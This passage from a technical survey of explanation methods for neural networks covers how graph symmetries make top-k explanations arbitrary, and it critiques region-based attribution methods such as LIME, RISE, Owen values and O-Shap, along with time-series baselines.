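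Some tasks on graphs require different outputs for equivalent nodes, and Morris, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks define a weaker form of equivariance that allows this. Treating equivalent nodes differently in an explanation would be of doubtful benefit, because the explanation would show a distinction that the model does not make.

### Why one smallest explanation may not exist

Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, worked out the consequences for graph networks. The symmetries of a graph are its automorphisms, which *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025) defines as reorderings of the nodes that map the set of edges to itself. A node's orbit is the set of nodes that automorphisms can map it to, and an edge's orbit is defined the same way. Xu and colleagues also require automorphisms to preserve the network's input node features,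 so a carbon atom can only trade places with another carbon atom.

One example is 1,4-dinitrobenzene, a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygens) at each end. Rotating the molecule by 180 degrees swaps the two groups. The network gives the same output for any subset of the bonds as for its rotated counterpart, so if one is a valid explanation, the other is too. This holds for any test of validity based on the network's outputs.

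Xu and colleagues consider three properties of a rule for choosing explanations. A single-valued rule returns one subset, and a minimal rule returns a valid subset from which nothing can be removed. Under a neutral rule, applying an automorphism to the graph rearranges the reported subset in the same way. A rule with all three properties exists for a given graph if and only if at least one minimal valid explanation is unchanged by every automorphism.

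An automorphism maps the graph to itself, so a single-valued rule must return the same subset before and after the automorphism is applied. A neutral rule must also return the transformed subset afterward, so the automorphism must leave the subset unchanged. Conversely, if some minimal explanation is unchanged by every automorphism, the rule can return that one.

For signal B with max pooling, a set of positions is valid if the output stays at 1 when all other positions are set to 0. The minimal valid sets are the two runs. The shift by six swaps them, so no rule can have all three properties. With sum pooling, the output is 2, and keeping it at 2 requires all six ones. The shift leaves this set unchanged, so the conflict disappears. The conflict therefore depends on redundancy as well as symmetry.

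When no minimal explanation is unchanged, a rule can still be neutral in two ways. It can return the union of the equivalent explanations, which for signal B is all six ones. The union is not minimal, and it is guaranteed to be valid only if adding parts never invalidates an explanation. The rule can instead return the explanations as alternatives, which for signal B are "positions 3 to 5, or positions 9 to 11". This seems the better answer for signal B because it also shows that either run is enough.

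### Which list lengths force an arbitrary choice

A list of exactly $k$ parts can be arbitrary even if the explanation need not be minimal. Let $t$ be the $k$-th highest score, and let $a$ be the number of parts that score above $t$. A list of the highest-scoring parts must include all $a$ of them and fill the other $k-a$ places with parts that score exactly $t$. Xu and colleagues prove that a neutral list exists exactly when $k-a$ equals the combined size of some of the orbits tied at $t$. Otherwise, every such list includes some parts of an orbit and leaves out others.

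In signal B, the positions in three orbits tie for the highest Shapley value: {3, 9}, {4, 10} and {5, 11}. Of the lists with one to six positions, only those with two, four or six can be neutral. Software can still return an arbitrary list when a neutral one exists. For $k=4$, taking the first four tied positions gives 3, 4, 5 and 9, which splits two orbits, although 3, 4, 9 and 10 would split none.

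In 1,4-dinitrobenzene without its hydrogen atoms, the twelve bonds form two orbits of two and two orbits of four if the network does not distinguish bond types. Every orbit has an even number of bonds, so no list with an odd number of bonds can be neutral. If the four orbits have different scores, a list of the ten highest-scoring bonds is neutral when the lowest-scoring orbit has two bonds but not when it has four.

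The central step of the proof is that a permutation maps a set to itself exactly when the set is a union of whole orbits. Xu and colleagues proved this in 96 lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, without assuming any axioms.

### Symmetric molecules and arbitrary lists

Symmetric inputs are common among molecular graphs, although researchers who study symmetry in machine learning often set such inputs aside because they have probability zero when inputs vary continuously. Xu and colleagues computed the automorphisms exactly and found at least one besides the identity in 93.4% of the 4,337 molecules in Mutagenicity, a standard dataset for testing graph explanations. The same was true of all 188 molecules in the smaller MUTAG dataset and 88.4% of 250 protein graphs.

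Not every symmetry affects a given list. Across three datasets, between 19.5% and 39.8% of list lengths from 1 to 20 had no neutral list.

MUTAG contains 25 molecules in which an automorphism swaps two nitro groups. The table shows how many of the lists for these molecules included exactly one of the two groups. GNNExplainer learns a mask over the edges by optimisation, while the other two methods use gradients. The ratio compares the total scores of the two groups.

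| Method | Ratio of scores | One group only, $k=5$ | One group only, $k=8$ | One group only, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 1 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.00 | 2 of 25 | 3 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| GNNExplainer | 1.67 | 4 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

In each of these cases, swapping the reported bonds for their counterparts left the network's output the same, up to rounding. The gradient methods scored the groups equally, and only the list favoured one. A chemist who saw the list could easily conclude that the other nitro group did not matter. The rate is uncertain because there were only 25 molecules, and Xu and colleagues give an interval of 11.5% to 43.4% for 6 of 25.

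GNNExplainer can also give two interchangeable groups different scores. In one molecule it scored them 3.515 and 1.198, although the network's outputs for the two groups' subgraphs were identical to the last bit. This can happen because the best masks come in symmetric pairs, and an optimiser that starts from random values can converge to either mask in a pair.

Xu and colleagues also tested their criterion against the networks' behaviour by applying the graph's automorphisms to each reported list and running the network on the original and moved lists. In all 21,298 cases, the criterion correctly predicted whether a different, equally good list existed. Since the theory guarantees equal outputs, this mainly rules out errors in the code, and Xu and colleagues describe it as a consistency check.

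The order in which a file lists tied edges usually decides which of them are reported. This order has no chemical meaning, but changing it changed the reported edges for up to 10.6% of the symmetric graphs and for none of the asymmetric ones. Even a fixed order may not make the choice repeatable. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torch.topk*, the indices of tied elements can vary between calls. NVIDIA's *Top-K* documentation allows any valid choice among the elements tied at the cutoff when a program does not require deterministic results.

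### A perfect stability score for an arbitrary choice

A common check on an explainer is to run it several times and compare the lists of important features it returns. In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) compared lists using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. For lists of ten edges, GNNExplainer scored between 0.18 and 0.80 on six datasets, although the quality of its explanations barely changed. Kosan and colleagues concluded that several equally good explanations exist and that showing only one is incomplete.

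This score does not distinguish the only good list from an arbitrary choice that the software repeats. For signal B, software that always returns 3, 4 and 5 scores 1. Software that picks either of the two runs with equal probability scores 0.5 on average, because two lists are either identical or have nothing in common. The first method looks more reliable only because it always makes the same arbitrary choice, which hides the other run.

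Xu and colleagues measured the same effect on graphs. Breaking ties by array position scored 1.0000, choosing at random within the orbit scored 0.8005, and reporting the whole orbit scored 1.0000. But they do not attribute GNNExplainer's low scores to symmetry, because when two of its runs gave different lists, the lists were exact symmetric counterparts in only 0.4% of cases.

Retraining can also reverse a ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study tabular data with correlated features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. They prove that a ranking cannot at once reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. For two features with the same role, retraining reverses the order up to half the time. They propose averaging the scores over many models and reporting ties. In the graph networks, the equally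 good explanations belong to a single trained model, so the problem appears without retraining.

### Symmetry from information the network does not receive

Two parts can differ in the data and still be interchangeable for the model. The usual formula of a nitro group has a double bond to one oxygen and a single bond to the other. The main network in Xu and colleagues' tests received the atoms and their connections but not the bond types, so swapping the two oxygens didn't change its input. Every MUTAG molecule contained such a pair. On average, 16.2% of a molecule's bonds belonged to an orbit that would have been split if the input had included bond types.

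The nitro group is a harmless example, because its two oxygen bonds are equal in reality and differ only in the drawn formula. But the same thing would happen with any difference that the input leaves out. If a list then names only one of the two bonds, readers can infer a chemical reason for a choice that was determined by array order.

Adding the missing information helps only if the network learns to use it. On MUTAG, a network that received bond types distinguished 99.7% of the node pairs that differed only in bond type. The same network with a constant in place of the bond type distinguished none. On Mutagenicity, where one bond type accounts for 82.8% of the bonds, a network with bond types distinguished only 13.9% of such pairs.

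Graph networks also fail to distinguish some pairs of nodes that no automorphism relates. Xu and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients gave equal scores to only 20.0% of 325 such pairs, compared with all 731 pairs related by an automorphism. A gradient depends on every path through the network, so two nodes with the same internal representation can still have different effects on the output.

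### Reporting whole orbits

Xu and colleagues propose adding edges to the list one whole orbit at a time, starting with the orbit that has the highest average score, until the list has at least $k$ edges. This way, the list never splits an orbit. On MUTAG, finding the orbits took a median of 0.11 milliseconds per molecule, and the lists grew by 0.43 edges on average. Deleting the reported edges lowered the network's score for the predicted class by 5.1425, compared with 5.1312 for ordinary lists. Xu and colleagues also suggest reporting how many automorphisms the graph has and choosing a list length that does not split an orbit.

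The method takes little computation, but it can mix parts of different explanations. For signal B and $k=3$, it adds two orbits and might return positions 3, 4, 9 and 10. This list covers the two runs equally but contains neither in full, so the toy model outputs 0 when given only these four positions. A deletion test would not reveal the problem, because deleting these positions breaks both runs and lowers the output from 1 to 0. When a pattern needs several parts together, it is safer to find one complete explanation first and then report its symmetric counterparts as alternatives.

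### Near-ties in images and audio

Xu and colleagues tested only graphs, and photographs and sound recordings are almost never exactly symmetric. Applying their result to images and audio is therefore an inference, but there are good reasons to expect a similar problem.

Features can tie exactly even when the input as a whole is not symmetric. For example, a ring with ones at positions 3 to 5, 8 to 10 and 12 has no shift or reflection symmetry. With max pooling, however, each of the six ones in the two runs has a Shapley value of 1/6, and the lone 1 has a value of 0. The same could happen with repeated icons in a screenshot or a looped sample in a piece of music. A search for symmetries of the whole input would miss these ties.

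Natural copies are rarely identical, so near-ties should be more common than exact ties. Suppose two similar objects produce responses of 0.900 and 0.899 under max pooling. If each object is one player, their Shapley values are 0.4505 and 0.4495. The impossibility result does not apply, because the stronger object does score higher, but a list with room for only one of them still leaves out the other, whose value is almost the same.

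The order of nearly tied parts can also change when the picture shifts. If a shift changes a network's output by at most $d$, it can change the difference between two single-location effects by up to $2d$. The output for the unaltered picture cancels out of that difference, leaving two altered outputs that can each change by up to $d$. Two locations whose effects differ by less than $2d$ could therefore swap places, so it would be reasonable to report them as tied.

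Experiments on tabular data confirm that close scores make lists of the most important features unstable. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared repeated runs of a sampling method for Shapley values on credit data. The scores as a whole changed very little between runs, but with one type of network and one of the sampling schemes, the most important feature differed between runs in 42.9% of comparisons.

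Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a way to choose how many features to list. They run the explainer many times and find the largest number of top features whose scores overlap little across runs. This would reveal ties that can't be seen in the list, since equal scores overlap completely. But it measures differences only relative to the explainer's own randomness, so a nearly deterministic explainer can get the maximum stability score even if its feature scores differ by a negligible amount.

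In related work on images, researchers have counted the separate regions that are each enough for the prediction. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets that kept at least 90% of a VGG network's confidence. Their widest search found two or more sets with no patch in common for about 18% of images. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, searched without a fixed grid and, at the same confidence level, found at least two separate regions for 48% of images on ResNet50. When a region only had to receive the same top label as the whole picture, the share rose to 92%. The count depends on the search and the threshold. More recent work, such as *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025), also collects several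 minimal regions per image.

These regions can show different things, such as a bird's head and its wing. They can also differ in size and confidence, so there may be a good reason to prefer one. But showing only that region can hide a fault. In one of Chockler and colleagues' examples, ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two of the sufficient regions included part of the racket. A third showed only part of the player's shorts, and the network gave it the same label with slightly higher confidence.

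## Perturbing regions instead of single pixels

Most perturbation methods for images, including the searches for sufficient regions in photographs, keep or cover whole areas of the image at once. A convolutional filter responds to a neighbourhood of pixels, and any single pixel is usually a small part of that neighbourhood.

On the toy ring, position 4 lies in the three filter windows centred on positions 3, 4 and 5, so changing it can change three responses. In an image, a 3-by-3 filter with a stride of 1 covers every interior pixel nine times. After a second such layer, the pixel can affect 25 locations, and after a tenth, 441. The size of the effect depends on the thresholds in those layers. Removing one of the three ones in the toy model eliminates the whole response, but removing one pixel of a dog's ear changes the response of a more tolerant detector very little.

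Removing a region tests whether the output depends on anything inside it. With sum pooling, removing positions 3 to 5 of signal B together lowers the output from 2 to 1, and so does removing positions 9 to 11. These two effects add up to the output of 2, whereas the six single-location effects added up to 6. With max pooling, both effects are still zero because the remaining copy of the pattern keeps the output at 1. Removing regions therefore corrects the overcounting within a pattern, but not the redundancy between copies.

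### Sliding windows

The simplest region method is the sliding window that Zeiler and Fergus used. A pixel's score can be the average drop in output over all windows that cover it. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) describes this procedure for a 5-by-5 window that moves one pixel at a time. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a 64-by-64 window with a stride of 8 on photographs 224 pixels wide, which takes 441 runs of the network if the window stays inside the picture.

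The averaging blurs the map. With a window of three positions and a stride of 1, every window that touches the run in signal A removes the response. The scores are 1 at positions 3, 4 and 5, 2/3 at positions 2 and 6, and 1/3 at positions 1 and 7. The four empty positions get nonzero scores because some windows that cover them also cover part of the run.

A larger window can mislead badly when the pattern repeats. With max pooling, a window of five positions changes the output for signal B only if it damages both runs, which happens only when the window is centred at position 1 or 7, in the middle of the gaps. After averaging, positions 4 and 10, the centres of the two runs, score 0, and every other position scores 0.2.

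The proof that single-location maps follow every shift also works for windows, provided the shift moves each window onto a window in the set. With a stride of $s$, this holds only for shifts by multiples of $s$. Suppose the windows on the ring are the blocks 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12. For signal A, the first two blocks each have an effect of 1, so the map highlights six positions. After a shift by one place, the run in the signal fills the second block, and the map highlights only three. A stride of 8 therefore guarantees consistent maps only for shifts by multiples of eight pixels, even on a perfectly invariant network. A stride of 1 removes this limit, but the 64-by-64 window would then require running the network 25,921 times.

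Statistical independence between the features inside a patch and those outside isn't enough to make occlusion an unbiased estimate of the patch's Shapley value, although Sarpong and Commey consider it sufficient. The two runs in signal B interact in a model with max pooling even if they occur independently of each other, so removing one has an effect of 0, while its Shapley value is 1/2.

### Superpixels and LIME

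A superpixel is a group of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, so its outline can follow an object's edge where a square window would cut across it. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, perturbs many superpixels at once and fits a simple model to the results. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into $d$ superpixels.
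2. Draw random lists $z$ of $d$ zeros and ones. Keep the superpixels marked 1 and cover those marked 0.
3. Run the network on every altered image.
4. Weight each result by $\exp(-D/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between $z$ and the list of all ones, so that images closer to the original count for more.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from $z$. Its coefficients are the scores of the superpixels.

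According to *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026), the original software by default covers each superpixel with its own mean colour and fits the linear model by ridge regression, which discourages large coefficients. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the defaults as 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples.

LIME's explanations are less local than its name suggests. If each of 50 superpixels has an even chance of staying visible, only about one in 84,000 random samples has ten or fewer covered. LIME therefore mostly describes how the network responds to images that are about half covered.

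This makes LIME better at finding redundant copies. Suppose the two runs in signal B are two of the regions. With max pooling and no distance weights, each run gets a coefficient of 1/2, because it matters in the half of the samples that hide the other run. With $k$ copies, the coefficient is $1/2^{k-1}$. Distance weights bring the result closer to that of removing one region at a time. If the two runs are the only regions, $\sigma=1$ and $D$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance, each coefficient falls to 0.35.

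Whether LIME's map shifts with the image depends on the segmentation as well as the samples. A common algorithm, SLIC, assigns pixels to cluster centres by colour and position, then moves the centres and repeats. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) explains that the centres start on a uniform grid across the image. If the picture moves by less than the grid spacing, the centres start on different parts of each object and may produce different superpixels. LIME's scores can therefore change even if the network's output stays the same.

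### Random masks

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) needs no segmentation. Petsiuk and colleagues start with a 7-by-7 grid and set each cell to 1 with probability $p=0.5$ and to 0 otherwise. They enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with smooth transitions between cells, and cut out a 224-by-224 area at a random offset of up to 32 pixels. They multiply the image by this mask, run the network, and repeat the process with 4,000 masks for one network (VGG16) and 8,000 for another (ResNet50). The score of pixel $u$ is

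$$S(u)=\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(u)]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_n)\,M_n(u),$$

where $N$ is the number of masks and $\mathbb{E}[M(u)]$ is the mask's average value at $u$. If the masks contained only zeros and ones, this would estimate the average output when the pixel is visible.

An empty area therefore does not score zero. Suppose each run in signal B fills one mask cell and the model uses max pooling. A run scores 1 because keeping it is enough. An empty cell scores 0.75, the probability that at least one run is visible. With $k$ copies, a copy scores $(1-p)^k$ higher than an empty cell, which is only 0.03 for five copies.

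In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) encountered this with a photograph of several goldfish. They ran RISE three times with independent sets of 32,768 masks, and the three maps disagreed at $p=0.5$ but agreed at $p=0.1$. They suggest that when half the picture is covered, nearly every mask leaves at least one goldfish visible and so gets a high score. The formula supports this explanation, since for five copies the difference rises from 0.03 to 0.59 when $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

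However, a low $p$ works poorly for patterns that span several cells. If every position in signal A is its own cell, the difference between a position in the run and an empty one is $p^2(1-p)$. This difference falls from 0.125 at $p=0.5$ to 0.009 at $p=0.1$, so no single value of $p$ suits both repeated objects and large ones.

Brunke and colleagues compared three maps for each of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs. At $p=0.5$, the maps were similar enough to meet their cutoff for only 389 photographs. They took the cutoff from the peak of a histogram of distances and checked it by eye, so another reasonable cutoff would give a different count. Still, they used four times as many masks as Petsiuk and colleagues did for the same type of network.

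As in single-location removal with random baselines, the explanation from RISE can follow a shift of the image only on average, and only if the mask wraps around the edges and shifting it does not change its probability. The actual procedure nearly meets this condition. It stretches seven cells over 256 pixels, which puts them about 37 pixels apart, but the random offset covers only 32 pixels, so some alignments between the grid and the image are more likely than others.

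### Learned smooth masks

The fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues replace random sampling with a search for the best region. The optimiser adjusts a coarse mask $\bar m$, and the method spreads each of its points with a smooth bump $k$ that has a height of 1 at its centre:

$$m(u)=\max_v\; k(u-v)\,\bar m(v).$$

Taking the maximum keeps the mask's peaks at full height and its slopes gentle, whereas ordinary blurring would lower the peaks and leave few pixels fully visible. The method enforces the area by sorting the mask's values and penalising their squared distance from a list with the required number of zeros and ones. Fong and colleagues ran 1,600 optimisation steps for each of six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image. This takes 9,600 forward and backward passes per picture.

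The coarse mask is defined on a lattice, so shifting the input by an amount that isn't a multiple of the lattice spacing changes which masks are possible relative to its content. If the input contains interchangeable copies, as signal B does, returning a single best mask also requires an arbitrary choice between them, just as returning a short list of features does.

### The Owen value

Shapley values can treat whole regions as players, but then every pixel in a region receives the same score. The Owen value goes further and divides each region's credit among its members. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, describe it as applying the Shapley value twice, between groups and within them. Let the image consist of $K$ groups, let $G$ be the group that contains pixel $i$, and let $\mathcal G$ be the set of all groups. Then

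$$\omega_i=\sum_{T\subseteq\mathcal G\setminus\{G\}}\frac1K\binom{K-1}{|T|}^{-1}\sum_{S\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\frac1{|G|}\binom{|G|-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(Q_T\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q_T\cup S)\big],$$

where $Q_T$ contains all pixels of the groups in $T$. This is the average effect of adding $i$ when the groups arrive in random order and each group's members arrive together, also in random order.

The choice of groups can change the scores considerably. The table shows the toy model's scores for a single run when the groups are the blocks 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12.

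| Ones at | Shapley values of the three ones | Owen values of the three ones |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |

In the first row, the run needs members of two blocks, so each block gets half the credit. Position 3 gets all of its block's half, while positions 4 and 5 share the other half. The Owen value is equivariant if the groups move with the input, but not if they stay in place. Naudot and colleagues also warn that scores from different partitions are not directly comparable, because changing the partition changes the game.

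SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values, offers an explainer that applies this idea to a hierarchy of groups. As Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) explain in *ShapBPT*, it halves the picture along its longer side, then halves the halves, and can continue down to single pixels. When a region is split, each half's score is the average of its scores with the other half visible and with it hidden. Expanding a balanced tree to depth $d$ takes on the order of $4^d$ runs, so the software sets a fixed limit on runs and always splits the region with the highest total score next. A region can therefore remain undivided if the positive and negative scores of its parts cancel.

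A hierarchy of fixed halves also has less symmetry than a regular grid, because only shifts by half the picture's width or height map the whole hierarchy onto itself. Rashid and colleagues instead build the tree from the picture, starting with single pixels and repeatedly merging neighbouring regions that have similar colours and compact shapes. Apart from the effects of ties and borders, such a tree shifts with the image. The 20 participants in their study preferred the resulting maps. This is evidence that the maps are easy to read, but people can also prefer a tidy map that misrepresents the network.

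### Do Shapley's axioms suit convolutional networks?

In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) give a more fundamental reason for grouping pixels. They argue that two of the axioms that define the Shapley value do not suit convolutional networks. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to any pixel that does not change the output, whichever other pixels are visible. The symmetry axiom gives equal scores to two pixels that contribute equally to every set of other pixels.

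Their objection to the dummy axiom is that a filter's response can survive the loss of any one pixel because the neighbouring pixels make up for it. Every pixel in the region would then score zero, although the region as a whole matters. But suppose that we add the pixels $i_1,\dots,i_n$ of a region $G$ one at a time to a set $S$ of visible pixels:

$$v(S\cup G)-v(S)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[v(S\cup\{i_1,\dots,i_t\})-v(S\cup\{i_1,\dots,i_{t-1}\})\big].$$

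If the region matters, the left side is nonzero for some $S$, so at least one term on the right is also nonzero. The pixel in that term changes the output in some coalition, so the dummy axiom does not apply to it. The objection is correct about removing pixels one at a time from the complete image. In signal B with max pooling, each such removal changes nothing, but each of the ones has a Shapley value of 1/6.

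Zhou and colleagues object to the symmetry axiom because its condition rarely holds in images, where a pixel's contribution depends on its location and neighbours. If so, the axiom rarely applies, which does no harm. When the condition holds, as it does for the six ones in signal B, equal scores are reasonable. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that similar pixels in different places may activate different filters. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every location, so away from the borders any difference comes from the neighbours or from later layers that depend on position.

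Zhou and colleagues' replacement axioms include a "group dummy" axiom, which gives every pixel in a group a score of zero if the whole group never changes the output. The Owen value does not satisfy this axiom. For example, if one pixel in a group of two raises the output by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, the group has no effect, but the pixels have Owen values of 1 and −1. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) states the axiom correctly, for the group's total rather than for each member. Because the Owen value is a weighted average of a pixel's own effects, it also still satisfies the ordinary dummy axiom, which Zhou and colleagues reject.

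The "group symmetry" axiom, as stated, compares two pixels only when all other groups are hidden. For signal A and the blocks in the table, positions 1 and 3 both add nothing in that case, so the axiom requires equal scores, but their Owen values are 0 and 1/2, which violates it.

The printed formulas also multiply by the binomial coefficients where they should divide by them. The weights of a Shapley value should add up to 1, but with twelve locations the printed ones add up to 58,786. Naudot et al. and Chen et al. both give the correct weights, written with factorials. The error is probably a misprint, because Zhou et al. require the scores to add up to the change in output, and with the printed weights they would not.

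Groups are still useful for images because they leave a manageable number of coalitions, and because a reader can make more sense of 50 regions than of 50,000 pixels. These reasons are practical and don't require giving up any axiom.

### How O-Shap divides an image

O-Shap starts with an edge detector. It keeps strong brightness changes, using the 75th and 90th percentiles as its two thresholds, and thickens the edges to close small gaps. The enclosed areas are the first segments. For neighbouring segments $G_i$ and $G_j$, it then computes

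$$w_{ij}=|f(G_i)-f(G_j)|,$$

where $f(G)$ is the network's output when only $G$ is visible and the mean value covers the rest. It merges segments with similar outputs, usually over four or five levels. The edges and the outputs both move with the picture if the network is invariant, so in principle these segments can follow a shift, apart from ties and borders.

The aim is that if the network recognises a category in a segment, it also recognises it in every larger segment containing that one. Zhou and colleagues' proof assumes that a merged segment's output is the average of its parts' outputs. This is false for the toy model, where positions 3, 4 and 5 each give 0 alone but give 1 together. The merging rule has the same weakness, because a fragment too small for the network to recognise gives about the same output as empty background, so the rule does not favour merging it with the rest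 of the object first. The method should work best when the initial edges already enclose a complete pattern.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method with a ResNet50 on photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. Higher scores are better.

| Measure | O-Shap | SHAP | h-Shap | Sliding window | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.3375 | 0.2780 | 0.2248 | 0.1794 | 0.1304 |
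| Attribution on the object | 0.5692 | 0.5659 | 0.4779 | 0.4700 | 0.2653 |
| Agreement with a box around the object | 0.4707 | 0.6149 | 0.4937 | 0.4015 | 0.3729 |

These measures compare the map with people's outline of the object, not with the evidence the network used. Segments that follow visible edges therefore have an advantage in the first row even if the network relies on the background. The paper lists a perturbation test among its measures but leaves it out of the results table. It compares O-Shap's segments with SLIC and rectangular ones only through example heat maps. So there is fair evidence that O-Shap outlines objects better, but little evidence that it describes the network more accurately.

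The claims about speed also need care. For a tree that divides each segment in two, the number of runs grows with the square of the number of pixels, reaching about 2.5 billion for a 224-by-224 image. O-Shap took 2.52 seconds per image, so the implementation must skip most of the tree or stop at larger segments. When the images grew from 32 to 256 pixels wide, its time increased tenfold, from 0.32 to 3.19 seconds. SHAP's time increased from 1.64 to 4.19 seconds, far less than the exponential growth Zhou and colleagues describe, presumably because the software approximates the exact values.

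### How much segmentation and sampling matter

In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) split these methods into steps and recombined them into more than 300 versions. They tested the versions on 1,000 photographs and three older convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They scored each version by comparing how the output fell when they covered the least important pixels first with how it fell when they covered the most important first. A higher score is better.

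With a regular grid and one score per region, the results of the LIME, SHAP and RISE scoring formulas differed by at most 1.4 percentage points on average. For RISE's formula, replacing the grid with SLIC superpixels raised the result from 15.8% to 18.0%, and smoothing the scores across region borders raised it further to 18.8%. Sampling mattered even more. Covering one region at a time gave a result of 13.3%, compared with 25.6% for covering thousands of random combinations of regions.

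The difference between formulas is small partly because RISE and LIME without distance weights rank regions identically when there are enough samples. Suppose each region stays visible independently with probability $p$. Let $\mu$ be the average output over all samples and $r$ the average when a given region is visible. RISE scores the region as $r$, and LIME scores it as $(r-\mu)/(1-p)$. The rankings match because $\mu$ and $p$ are the same for every region. The formulas' results differ more when samples are scarce. With 50 random samples, RISE's formula scored 16.0% and LIME's 6.8%, because LIME had to fit about 50 coefficients to 50 results.

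Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects of segmentation in scanned documents (*When Superpixels Fail on Documents*). They ran LIME repeatedly on a ResNet-50 that sorts documents by type, then measured how well the rankings from different runs agreed (1 is perfect agreement) and how much of the variation in the network's output LIME's linear model explained.

| Regions | Agreement between runs | Variation explained |
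|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Boxes around text | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes plus a 30-by-10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

Telnoff and colleagues credit the better results to regions that match the document's structure. But the plain 4-by-4 grid, which ignores the content, was the most stable, so having fewer regions probably explains much of the improvement in stability. Even with the text boxes, the linear model missed over 40% of the variation, so a stable explanation can still describe the network poorly.

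The choice of regions also determined whether a known fault was visible. Many documents in this collection carry an identification code that reveals their type, and earlier work had found that networks rely on these codes. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first for 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions for only five of those 15, and its average rank for the other ten was about 39. SLIC had merged the small code with the surrounding paper. Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 documents by the text-box result, so this comparison does not measure how often either method is right, but it shows that a segmentation can hide a network's reliance on a shortcut.

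### Filling in the removed region

Covering a large region creates a picture unlike any in the training data, and the cover itself may affect the network's output. Brunke and colleagues ran RISE with black, grey, white and blurred baselines and found that the maps could change completely. In one photograph, the number of people the map highlighted depended on the baseline.

No fixed colour always solves this. Lindl and colleagues tried eight fixed rules for choosing LIME's replacement colour, such as the mean colour of the region, of its neighbours or of the whole image. On a photograph of a sticking plaster, LIME did not identify the plaster as the most important region under any of these rules. A region's outline can still reveal what was there, and a replacement close to the original colour removes very little information.

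Generative infilling instead fills the removed region with a plausible continuation of its surroundings. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* added it to LIME in 2019. Lindl and colleagues used a newer infilling network, LaMa, and their version did identify the plaster. They used an image classifier's features to measure how far the altered images were from real photographs. The distance was 6.7 with LaMa, 30.5 with the usual mean colours and 56.5 with the older infilling network, so generated content is not always more realistic than a flat colour. With LaMa, the explanations took about 12 seconds instead of 4 and varied slightly more between runs.

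A good infilling network can also restore what the mask was supposed to remove. When a thin edge of some rose hips remained visible, LaMa painted the rose hips back in. Extending the mask by a few pixels prevented this. Repeated patterns could cause the same problem at a larger scale, since the most plausible fill for a gap in a row of identical windows is another window. Removing a window would then have no effect even under sum pooling, where a uniform cover would have revealed that window's contribution.

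*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) lists two alternatives to finding better replacements for removed regions: training the network on masked images and designing it to handle missing regions. Training on masked images can work well but requires a lot of computation and access to the model. It also produces a different network, whose explanations may not apply to the original.

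## Segments, shapelets and frequencies in time series

Networks that classify heart recordings or engine noise often use one-dimensional convolutions, whose filters cover a few neighbouring time steps. These filters detect short shapes, such as the spike of a heartbeat, which may occur anywhere in the recording. A single time step is therefore a poor unit of explanation, just as a single pixel is in an image. Another difficulty is that time series often have no value that represents "nothing happened here".

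### A baseline for a dip

Before training, researchers usually rescale each series so that its mean is zero. Rezaei and Liu (2024) point out in *Explanation Space* that zero then no longer represents absence. A switched-off appliance uses no power, but its "off" level becomes negative after rescaling. In a heart recording, inactivity appears as a nearly constant stretch at the signal's resting level, which may not be zero.

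Take the series 2, 2, 0, 2, 2, which rests at 2 and dips at step 3. A filter with weights (1, −2, 1), a ReLU and max pooling over complete windows gives an output of 2 − 0 + 2 = 4. The map depends on what "removing" means:

| Way of removing | Effects at steps 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Replace the value with 0 | 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| Replace the value with 2 | 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 |
| Set the change since the previous step to 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2, 0 |

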